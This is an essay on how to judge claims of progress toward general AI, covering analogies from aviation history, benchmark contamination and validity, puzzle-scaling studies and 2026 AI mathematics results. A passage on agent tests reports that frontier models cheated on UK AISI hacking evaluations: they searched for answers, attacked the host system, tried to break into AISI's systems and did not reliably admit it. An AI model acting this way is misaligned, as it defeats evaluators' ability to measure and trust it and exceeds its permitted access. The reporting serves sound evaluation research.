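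Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for more than twenty years, argued in 2017 that there would be no fire alarm for general intelligence, meaning no event that would make everyone agree it was near. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. Enrico Fermi doubted that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, then produced the first one. Yudkowsky reasoned that if even these people did not see their breakthroughs coming, the feeling of not knowing how to do something is little evidence of how far away it is. His later book with Nate Soares also draws on the Wright brothers, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted in his review, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

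Fermi is the weaker example. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, recounts that Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility". When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said 10 percent, and Rabi objected that this was not remote. Events with a 10 percent chance happen fairly often, so the outcome is weak evidence that Fermi misjudged the odds.

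These stories are also a biased sample, because people rarely tell stories about scientists who dismissed an idea and were right. Mitchell's paper gives examples of the opposite error in AI: Herbert Simon predicted in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years, and Claude Shannon expected something close to a science-fiction robot within ten or fifteen years. Yudkowsky accepts that people who said "decades" were often correct. His cases count against confident predictions that general intelligence is far away, but they aren't evidence that it is near.

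### Birds, planes and brains

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, published a month after Brooks's aeroplane essay, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo drew the opposite conclusion from the history of flight. He imagined two people arguing in the late 1800s. One says that birds prove flight is possible, that the key quantity is an engine's power-to-weight ratio, and that people will fly soon after engines match bird muscle. The other replies that birds flap, soar and steer in ways nobody understands, and that evolution took an immense time to produce them.

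The optimist turned out to be right. Kokotajlo presents figures showing that the power-to-weight ratio of engines rose over the decades and reached that of bird muscle at about the time of the Wrights' flight. He suggests that the size of a neural network and the length of its training may play the same part in AI. Once computers could train a network as large as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime, working out the remaining details might take only a few years.

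Kokotajlo argues that more power makes a working design easier to find, because cruder designs will do. He does not claim that a stronger engine would have saved a bad design. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would still not have worked with a hundred times the power. The events of 1903 fit this argument reasonably well. Samuel Langley's rival aircraft had an engine of about 52 horsepower, against 12 for the Wrights, and it fell into the Potomac twice. The Wrights flew first because they understood control, but on Kokotajlo's account, engines determined the decade in which powered flight was achieved.

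Kokotajlo's main target is the argument that human-level AI must be far off because the brain is complex, efficient and mysterious. Suppose that a simple network ten times the size of a brain would be enough. Evolution would still have produced a complicated brain, because a head ten times larger would cost too much energy and would not fit through the birth canal. We should therefore expect to find complicated brains whether AI is easy or hard. In the language of probability,

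P(complex brain | AI is easy) ≈ P(complex brain | AI is hard)

and evidence that is equally likely either way should not change anyone's mind. A sceptic has to show that AI needs some particular feature of the brain, and also that researchers will not soon find a way to provide it.

This is a good test for sceptics to meet. The analogy itself proves less. Kokotajlo calls the case of flight "weak evidence" and would like to know whether other inventions with a model in nature followed the same pattern. His figures are incomplete, and many of the data points for steam engines use the weight of a whole locomotive. He guessed that power-to-weight ratio was the key before he had the data, but he already knew when people had learned to fly.

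Brooks and Kokotajlo both use the aeroplane as an analogy, and even rely on the same property of its engine. They disagree because Kokotajlo compares reaching human-level intelligence to getting into the air, as birds do, while Brooks compares it to reaching the Moon, which an aeroplane cannot do. Facts about aeroplanes can't settle which comparison is right.

### A limit that engineers saw coming

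Predicting the end of a successful technology is sometimes possible. By the 1920s advances in aerodynamics suggested that streamlined aircraft could fly far faster than they did, at speeds where the propeller would begin to fail. The tip of a propeller moves forward with the aircraft while it also goes round, so its speed through the air is

v(tip) = √(v(forward)² + v(rotation)²)

As a propeller's tip approaches the speed of sound, shock waves form and waste the engine's power. In the cold air at high altitude, sound travels at about 295 metres per second. An aircraft flying at 250 miles per hour can turn its propeller tips at up to 273 metres per second before they reach the speed of sound. At 500 miles per hour, that limit falls to about 190 metres per second.

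The historian Edward Constant called this kind of reasoning a presumptive anomaly. The existing technology still works, but science implies that it will fail under future conditions or that something quite different will do much better. Propeller aircraft were still breaking records when Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany began to develop jet engines. One of Whittle's early designs was for an aircraft that would fly 500 miles per hour at 69,000 feet.

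Engineers did not get the answer from an equation alone, though. *Air Reactions to Objects Moving at Rates Above the Velocity of Sound*, an early American report, describes and disputes a widespread belief among aeronautical engineers in a physical limit near the speed of sound. In the early 1920s, Buckingham's *Jet Propulsion for Airplanes* found that at 250 miles per hour a jet would burn about four times as much fuel as a propeller engine for the same useful work. The comparison was valid for the aircraft people then expected to build, but jets outperformed propellers at higher speeds and with better compressors than Buckingham had considered.

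Whittle and von Ohain had a formula for where the old method would start to fail and a sketch of what could replace it, both of which the AI debate lacks. To make the same case against neural networks, a sceptic would have to say at what point more training stops adding competence, and why. Brooks does not offer such a calculation, so his "We do not know" fairly describes his position.

### What an argument from analogy needs

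In an argument from analogy, a source, such as aircraft, resembles a target, such as AI, in some known respects, and we infer that the target probably shares a further feature of the source. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), nobody has found an acceptable rule for telling which of these arguments are valid. Counting similarities does not work, because many of them are irrelevant.

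Philosophers have instead proposed conditions that an analogy should meet. Mary Hesse required observable similarities between the source and the target, a causal connection in the source between the shared features and the feature being inferred, and no known difference in anything essential to that connection. According to the encyclopedia, these conditions are too strict because they would rule out analogies in mathematics, which has no causal connections. Paul Bartha's two conditions are looser. The source must contain a clear connection, which need not be causal, and there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference between source and target.

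Galileo's argument for mountains on the Moon passes this test. He saw points of light on the dark side of the line between lunar day and night, and he knew that on Earth the rising sun lights mountaintops before valleys. The connection between height and early light is clear on Earth, and light casts shadows the same way on the Moon.

Brooks's aeroplane analogy meets Bartha's first condition, since we know exactly why wings do not work in space. It is weaker on the second, because Brooks gives no reason to think that AI has a limit comparable to the point where the air runs out. Kokotajlo's bird analogy does somewhat better. Birds and aeroplanes need power to stay up for the same physical reasons, and larger networks with more training generally perform better. But no known law relates size to intelligence in the same way for brains and artificial networks, which could be a critical difference.

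Analogies support modest conclusions more easily than strong ones. Steam's long success did not last forever, which makes it plausible that the success of neural networks will not either. Szilard's story makes it plausible that experts can be wrong about what is impossible. Both possibilities deserve to be taken seriously, but neither analogy gives a probability or a date. The encyclopedia distinguishes between using an analogy to show that an idea is worth investigating and using it to make the idea more probable by some amount. Most people in the AI debate have shown only that their idea is worth investigating, but they write as if they had also shown it to be more probable.

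Several analogies for the same conclusion normally strengthen it, but only if people did not pick them because they fit. Brooks admits, "I started with the beliefs, and then found an analogy that works." The history of technology is long enough to supply an analogy for almost any belief, so finding one is nearly as likely when the belief is false as when it is true. By Kokotajlo's own reasoning about brains, finding one should hardly change anyone's mind. An analogy chosen this way can still explain clearly what Brooks thinks, but his reasons for thinking it have to come from somewhere else.

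No analogy can settle whether current methods lead to general intelligence, because each depends on the fact in dispute. The philosopher John Norton argues that facts about the target are what justify an analogical inference. If we knew what general competence depends on, we could say whether AI is more like a bird or a moonshot, but we would no longer need either comparison.

One difference between AI and a Moon landing does affect what we can find out. A reader commented under Brooks's 2020 essay that the space between the Earth and the Moon is empty, while the space between current AI and human-level AI is full of useful systems and fragments of minds. The reader preferred to compare AI with the synthesis of organic molecules, which people once thought required a vital force but chemists gradually mastered.

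The reader also saw the weakness in this, which is that useful intermediate stages might only encourage people to build longer ladders, rather than being parts of the eventual Moon rocket. When Benjamin Franklin suspected in 1749 that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, he listed twelve properties lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory and then wrote, "Let the experiment be made." Researchers can likewise test whether each intermediate AI system can manage related tasks that nobody prepared it for.

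## When does a benchmark score show competence?

Most tests of AI systems are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A score measures performance, but people usually want to know about competence, the ability behind the performance. Brooks warned against inferring competence from a good performance, but a bad one can be just as misleading.

Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in the 1960s to separate what speakers know about their language (competence) from how they use it in practice (performance). Someone who knows the grammar may still make mistakes when distracted or when a sentence gets too long to remember, so mistakes are poor evidence of ignorance. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* gives the extreme example of someone who can't read because their view is blocked but who still has the ability to read.

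The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this to machines in *PNAS* in 2020. People and machines often take a test under different conditions. According to *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Firestone argued that these conditions can affect the scores, which may then not reflect ability. A machine can succeed through a shortcut that doesn't require the ability being tested, or fail because of an unrelated obstacle.

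### Scores that are too high

The simplest cause is contamination, meaning that the training data contained the test questions. Pretraining text can include web pages with both a question and its answer, so the model may later reproduce the answer without being able to work it out. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) reports a possible case in the AIME, an American school mathematics contest. Human contestants did better in 2025 than in 2024, which suggests that the 2025 questions were easier, but AI models did worse on them. The 2024 questions had been online for longer, so the models may have learned some of the answers. This evidence is indirect, because different students took the contest each year.

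A shortcut is a feature of a test that lets a model get right answers without the ability being tested. AIME contestants may not use calculators, so the questions contain numbers that are easy to work with. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring what Matters* that a good AIME score would therefore not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

Benchmark designers have to work deliberately to rule out shortcuts. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, asked models to recover a hidden formula from examples, one term at a time. The known terms scramble the examples, so a solver needs them to unscramble the data and find the next term. The researchers also simulated a solver that ignored the known terms. It could still succeed when there were very few of them, but usually failed when there were many. On a test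 with only short formulas, it would have appeared to have an ability it lacked.

Developers can also tune a model to a test without training on its questions. If they try many versions and publish the best score, they are selecting partly for luck. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and each score has a random error of about 3 percentage points. The highest score will be about 6 points too high on average, and the excess will disappear on a new test. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that before releasing its Llama 4 models, Meta privately tested 27 versions on a site where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

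Agents can go further and interfere with the test itself. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes hacking tests by AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, that require a model to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated environment. Some models instead searched the internet for solutions, attacked the system they were running on, or probed the testing software for the answer. Every model tried to cheat some of the time. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when researchers asked them afterwards, so AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability score.

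The kinds of cheating varied widely between models. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often, which AISI takes as a sign that how developers train a model matters a great deal. In one test that AISI had mistakenly made unsolvable, the model kept trying to cheat and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. A high score on an agent test may partly reflect cheating if nobody has checked the transcripts.

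### Scores that are too low

Benchmark scores can understate competence by as much as they overstate it. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues at Yale had physicists check answers that six benchmarks had marked wrong. One problem was to find the tension in a rope that holds three balls together while a fourth rests on top. GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), where P is the weight of a ball, and the answer key had √6·P/18. The two are equal, but the grading program compared how the expressions were written and gave the model zero.

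Three of the benchmarks took their questions from public sources. The physicists checked 152 apparent failures on these and attributed only four to the model. The rest came from faulty questions or grading. On one of the three, PRISM-Physics, Sol's score rose from 13% to 95% after the corrections.

The corrected scores also need careful interpretation. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions by experts, Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. But the audit cut the number of questions from 202 to 116, and the average number of right answers per attempt fell from about 96 to 91, so the score rose only because questions were removed. The experts judged the removed questions to be faulty, but they had checked only questions that Sol got wrong on every attempt, so any faulty question that Sol got "right" even once stayed in. The increase on PRISM-Physics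 is more convincing, because the number of right answers rose from 13 to about 70.

### Does a test measure what its name suggests?

A benchmark can have sound questions, fair grading and no cheating, and still measure something other than the ability it is named after. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about that ability. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers study things they cannot measure directly, such as personality.

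*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two basic checks. Scores on tests of the same ability should broadly agree (convergent validity), and they should agree more with each other than with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If a mathematics test and a test of social understanding ranked every model in the same order, both might be measuring something more general, such as how well a model follows instructions.

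Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark creators address such questions. A team of 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models, selected from 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results, and 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what they claimed.

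These percentages are approximate, since agreement between two experts reviewing the same paper averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The papers also go only as far as 2024. A benchmark without evidence of validity may still be valid, but readers have no particular reason to believe it measures what its name suggests.

### Puzzles that get longer

Reasoning was one of the most common abilities these benchmarks were designed to test. Shojaee and colleagues thought contamination made the usual mathematics tests unreliable, so they used four puzzles whose size they could control. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length while the rules stay the same. The researchers asked each model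 for the full list of moves 25 times at each size and checked every move with a simulator.

*The Illusion of Thinking* tested reasoning models from early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on puzzles of increasing size. The models solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to nearly zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models also began to reason for less time, although they were well below their output limits. Giving them the correct algorithm did not help. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11. The paper suggested that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

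In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus concluded that such models had only a remote chance of reaching AGI. He conceded that many people make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, but replied that computers exist to handle long, tedious problems. That is a reasonable expectation of a computer, but failing to meet it is weak evidence against general intelligence, because people who fail at eight disks are still generally intelligent.

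Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the test. Some models had stopped early and explained that the full list would be too long. The river crossings with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three had no solution. Lawsen also asked models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always got it right, though he ran only a few trials.

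Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the impossible river crossings and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, and their main result held. With eight disks, the first wrong move usually came at about move 40 of 255, long before the models could have run out of space. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still struggled at around eight disks. Yet it reliably solved river crossings with 100 pairs when the boat held four people, and did much worse with four or five pairs when the boat held three. The length of a puzzle is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty.

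Accuracy can fall suddenly as tasks get longer, even if a model's reasoning has not broken down. If the model gets each move right with probability p, it completes N moves without a mistake with probability pᴺ.

| Disks | Moves | Success if 99% of moves are right | Success if 99.9% of moves are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

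A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will usually solve a five-disk puzzle and almost never solve a ten-disk one, although its accuracy per move is the same in both. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation by asking models for the opening moves of a ten-disk puzzle with shuffled labels. Accuracy fell with the number of moves, as it would if small random errors accumulated. But such errors cannot explain everything that Shojaee and colleagues found. Claude went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with ten, so its error rate was not constant.

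Later models can work for longer without a mistake. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), GPT-5 carried out 2,176 steps of a simple task in one turn, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves. The researchers split the puzzle into single moves and chose each move by a vote over repeated answers.

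Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, still found sudden drops in nine puzzles with models that included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They argue that a sudden drop is a sign of pattern matching because genuine reasoning would get worse gradually. But the shape of the curve cannot show which process produced it, since their own formula for success in the Tower of Hanoi, pᴺ, also drops suddenly.

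Koplow and colleagues found a similar collapse in frontier models on their hidden formulas, and it disappeared when the models could write and run code. Shojaee and colleagues deliberately ruled out tools, which makes sense for studying a model's unaided reasoning. Their result shows that the models of early 2025 were unreliable at carrying out long procedures exactly and without help. It does not show that a system able to run code would fail, and the systems that might become general intelligence can run code.

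### Predicting without understanding

Even a near-perfect score can hide a lack of understanding. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer to predict the paths of planets, and it did so very accurately. Newton explained such paths with a law of gravity:

F = G·m₁·m₂/r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. If the transformer had discovered this law, it should have easily learned to predict forces from a small amount of extra data. The researchers gave it that data, but when they used a program to find the formula that best fitted its predicted forces, the result was nonsense. An astronomer before Newton could have predicted a planet's path by continuing the curve, without knowing what holds the planet in orbit.

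The failure came partly from how the researchers set up the training. In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a transformer learned to fit elliptical orbits once it predicted positions as continuous numbers and trained on slightly noisy data. When its input was also limited to the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of force. So a transformer can find Newton's law, but here people had given it an important hint that the planet's recent motion was all it needed. These were small models trained only on orbits. Newton's law appears many times in the training data of large language models, so rediscovering it would be a poor test of them.

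Language models can have the opposite problem, stating a rule correctly but failing to apply it. Exams for people rely on a few well-chosen questions, because someone who misunderstands a concept will usually get at least one of them wrong. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) calls these keystone questions and argues that they work for AI only if AI misunderstands concepts in the same ways people do.

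The study tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time, but when they then judged whether examples fitted a concept they had just defined, they made 55% as many mistakes as they would have by guessing. One model correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme.

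The models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones probably make far fewer of these mistakes. GPT-6 Astra, for example, can apply advanced physics to new problems. But a correct definition from a model is still weaker evidence of understanding than one from a person, because the model's training data contains so many definitions.

### Clever Hans and unfamiliar minds

Melanie Mitchell calls AI a kind of "alien intelligence". In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she offers six principles for testing it, based on how psychologists study babies and animals. Babies and animals cannot reliably explain how they do things, so experimenters have to consider other explanations for their behavior and design controls to test them. They also vary the materials, study failures as closely as successes, and investigate how the subject produces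 its answers.

Mitchell's cautionary tale is about Clever Hans, a horse in early-1900s Germany that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out his answers with a hoof. When the psychologist Oskar Pfungst tried questioners who did not know the answer, or whom the horse could not see, Hans could no longer do it. He had been watching people for the slight movements they made when he reached the right number. His owner had been giving the answers away without knowing it. More correct answers would not have revealed that Hans relied on these movements, because the questioners made them every time.

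The comparison with animals also supports a defence of AI. A machine could fail a test that psychologists designed for people because the test depends on human habits, senses or memory that are unrelated to the ability being tested. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites research showing that the extra demands of a task can hide a model's abilities.

Researchers can also wrongly assume that a machine must work the way a brain does. Some had suggested that certain visual reasoning tasks need feedback connections, which carry signals back to earlier stages of processing. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski et al., 2021) found that the tasks might not need these connections.

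Without a test, this defence could excuse any failure. A defender should name the obstacle, remove it and see whether the model then succeeds. Koplow and colleagues did this by letting models run code. Sceptics should likewise name the suspected shortcut and block it.

### Physics problems without published answers

New problems are a good way to block one shortcut, remembering the answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 such problems from physicists around the world. Each had to have an answer that was easy to check, hard to guess and unpublished. A leading expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, but a physicist from a neighbouring specialty would need much longer.

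One problem concerns a type of black hole in four dimensions. A solver has to find a paper on a similar case in five dimensions, adapt its equations and solve them numerically. Even one of that paper's authors needed about a day. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the five-dimensional formulas without changing them, as one would expect from a system that matches a problem to the nearest published example. GPT-6 Astra adapted them correctly.

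Without human hints, Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems when it could run code and search the web, at an average cost of about $2.30 per problem. Without web search it solved 46. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34 with search, so the problems were not easy for every recent model. In February 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)*, by Chung, Gao and colleagues, reported that research-level problems in a different collection were mostly unsolved by AI models.

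Chandra and colleagues initially marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When the physicists rechecked, they found mistakes in their own solutions, and Astra had been right each time. This is stronger evidence of competence than the score, because a model could hardly have remembered or copied answers that the experts did not yet have.

A few experts had used AI to help solve their problems, so some solutions may have leaked. Each model attempted the full set only once in each condition, and the grading covered only final answers. In *PHYRD* (2026), a physics benchmark that also examines derivations, the remaining failures involved not only algebra but also missing arguments and the structure of theories.

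The problems also tested only part of a physicist's work. Contributors kept their most important open questions for their own papers, and most of the 50 problems extend a known result by known methods. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, current agents are not good at choosing interesting problems or at switching to an easier related problem when they get stuck. Astra's score is therefore strong evidence that it can carry out difficult calculations that someone else has specified, but much weaker evidence that it could run a research programme in physics.

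### A short test for any score

A reader who sees a new benchmark result, good or bad, can ask six questions about it.

1. **Could the model have seen the answers?** Problems written after training ended are best. If the questions are public, look for a result on a fresh set.
2. **Does the result survive changes that should not matter?** New names, numbers or wording should make little difference to a system that has the ability.
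3. **Did anyone read the transcripts and check the answer key?** The transcripts can reveal cheating, and the supposed failures may include right answers.
4. **Could something unrelated have caused the failure?** Find out whether the model had enough room to answer, the usual tools and a problem with a solution.
5. **Is the difference larger than chance?** If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error is about √(p(1 − p)/n). For 46 out of 50 that is nearly 4 percentage points, so a lead of one or two questions means little.
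6. **Is the claim about the same kind of task?** A score on set calculations supports claims about other set calculations. A claim about research, office work or general intelligence needs evidence from those tasks too.

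## Do gains in some fields carry over to others?

The simplest doubt about a model's good score is that it may have remembered the answers. Open mathematical problems remove this doubt because nobody has published solutions to them. In the second half of 2026, AI systems solved a great many open problems, including some famous ones. These results are strong evidence of competence in mathematics. How far they are evidence of competence in other fields depends on how the models became so good at mathematics, and on how well they do where a right answer is harder to recognise.

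### What the models did and what people did

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It says that all the function's "non-trivial" zeros lie on a single line in the complex plane, as Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. This limits how irregular the primes can be. If π(x) is the number of primes up to x and Li(x) is the standard estimate of that number, the hypothesis is equivalent to

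|π(x) − Li(x)| ≤ C · √x · log x

for some constant C. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, for example, and the estimate misses by only about 38,000.

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 after working on it with the company's model Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of who did what. By that account, he and Claude combined two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he found the real setting that resembled it. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me".

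His example starts from an older proof of a simpler relative of the hypothesis. That proof uses multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at the same point. Multiplicity has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers, so the pair drew on the simplified setting and tried a chain of transformations called theta lifts as a substitute. For a sum over numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain √X long, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.

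The proof consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step, so fluent but empty prose could not have passed. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers confirmed the proof within a day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several separately written programs accepted the proof.

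People also laid the groundwork for OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations in September. The equations describe how a fluid moves:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity, ν its viscosity, p its pressure divided by its density, and f an outside force. The equations assume that the fluid cannot be compressed. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow could break down in finite time. OpenAI's model proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, but did not settle the case without one.

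*The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof took at least $15 million of computing and that everyone agrees it built on an approach by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. How much other people contributed is disputed. The proof exists in Lean and as a 166-page paper, but *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites research showing that the two arguments do not correspond. The Lean check therefore supports the theorem but not the written explanation.

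OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that the models found the proof on 18 October and that a Lean version existed the next day. The result also settles Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The Kakeya conjecture concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle, and human mathematicians had settled it in three dimensions only the year before.

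A few famous successes could be a lucky selection, so lists of open problems provide better evidence. In August, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined well-known lists that existed before the AI results. It found that AI had helped solve three of the listed problems in 2026, and called this weak evidence of acceleration. In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months. That was more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a full year was four.

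Counting mentions favours problems with a name and a clear statement, which are also the easiest to give to a model. The 32 also include problems that people solved with heavy AI assistance. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results from the past decade. The count therefore does not support the suspicion that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which can be easier than proving a general statement.

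### The case that mathematics is special

Gary Marcus, who took the Tower of Hanoi results as a blow to language models, called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing", but he also gave clear reasons not to read much more into it. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Marcus points out that an exceptionally talented mathematician guided the work for months, which a general intelligence would not have needed. Alpöge and Claude also relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds of people, perhaps thousands, had built over several years. Medicine, business and robotics have no such library and no program that can certify an answer.

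Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, an "absolutely amazing use of brute force" that led to little outside chess. When OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once in October, Marcus (2026) had already objected in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that the company had not disclosed its procedure, its training or how often the model failed. He wrote that the system could be either a real step towards AGI or a clever use of Lean and artificial training data with "no generality whatsoever".

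In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (2026), the astrophysicist Adam Frank argues that mathematics was always going to be vulnerable to machines that apply rules step by step because, like chess, it runs on formal rules. Other sciences depend on experiments whose results nobody can deduce in advance.

Human guidance mattered a great deal for the Riemann hypothesis, but it cannot explain most of the October results. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that a single agent working from a single prompt produced almost all of them. People still chose the problems, and earlier mathematicians had developed the surrounding theory. In closer collaborations, it can be impossible to divide the credit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, refused to list one problem as "solved by AI" because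 its authors could not separate their reasoning from the model's.

Three days after Marcus asked for the failure rate, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, which means the model produced a result for roughly 9% of them. About 63% of the 372 results were full solutions, and another 27% settled special cases. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Mathematicians had tried and failed to solve these problems, so a 9% success rate is more impressive than it would be on routine work.

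Lean helps more with checking a proof than with finding one, since a checker can reject a bad step but doesn't propose a chain of theta lifts. Only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean certificate. GPT-6 Astra also solved nearly all of TheoPhysEval's new physics problems, which had no formal library to support them.

"Brute force" is a poor description too. Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical October result took somewhere between one and 20 million tokens and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000, whereas Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions every second. A model that writes so little has to choose its steps well, because almost every sequence of valid logical steps leads nowhere interesting. This is also a problem for Frank's argument, since mathematics had formal rules, and computers that could apply them, for decades before 2026, and the famous problems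 remained hard.

Within mathematics, the models carry ideas from one area to another. Quanta Magazine describes the first historically significant AI proof, of a problem by Paul Erdős, as innovative because it used ideas from a distant branch that nobody had successfully applied there. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer reports finding one of his favourite techniques in "deeply creative" solutions to two of OpenAI's problems, which he thought could hardly be further apart. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had spent much of her career on the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson quotes her as saying that OpenAI's paper proving the conjecture was horribly written and invented a "completely new bizarre code".

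Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude can write software and answer questions about law, so comparing the two misdescribes Claude. But the comparison may still be right in implying that gains in one field don't carry over to others. A single model can be good at both mathematics and law even if its training in mathematics did not improve its answers about law.

### Why checkable answers help so much

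Marcus's strongest point is that mathematics is a verifiable domain, a field where a machine can check whether an answer is right. This matters because of how reinforcement learning works.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and a checker passes two of them. Each pass earns a reward of 1 and each failure earns 0, so the average reward is 1/8. One common method subtracts that average from each attempt's reward, which gives the two successes a score of +7/8 and the 14 failures a score of −1/8. Training then changes the weights w in proportion to

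Σ (rᵢ − r̄) · ∂ log P(attempt i)/∂w

where rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, r̄ is the average, and P is the probability the model gave to writing that attempt. The change makes the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely. Nobody has to say which step was the good one. Over millions of attempts, steps that tend to lead to right answers gain probability and steps that don't tend to lose it.

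If all 16 attempts fail, or all 16 pass, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Developers therefore need a large supply of problems that the model sometimes solves. They can readily get these in mathematics and programming, and can replace the easy ones as the model improves.

The checker has to be very accurate when success is rare. The table assumes the checker never rejects a right answer but sometimes accepts a wrong one.

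| Share of attempts that are right | Rewarded attempts that are right, if the checker accepts no wrong answers | If it accepts 1% of wrong answers | If it accepts 5% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 92% | 69% |
| 1% | 100% | 50% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 9% | 2% |

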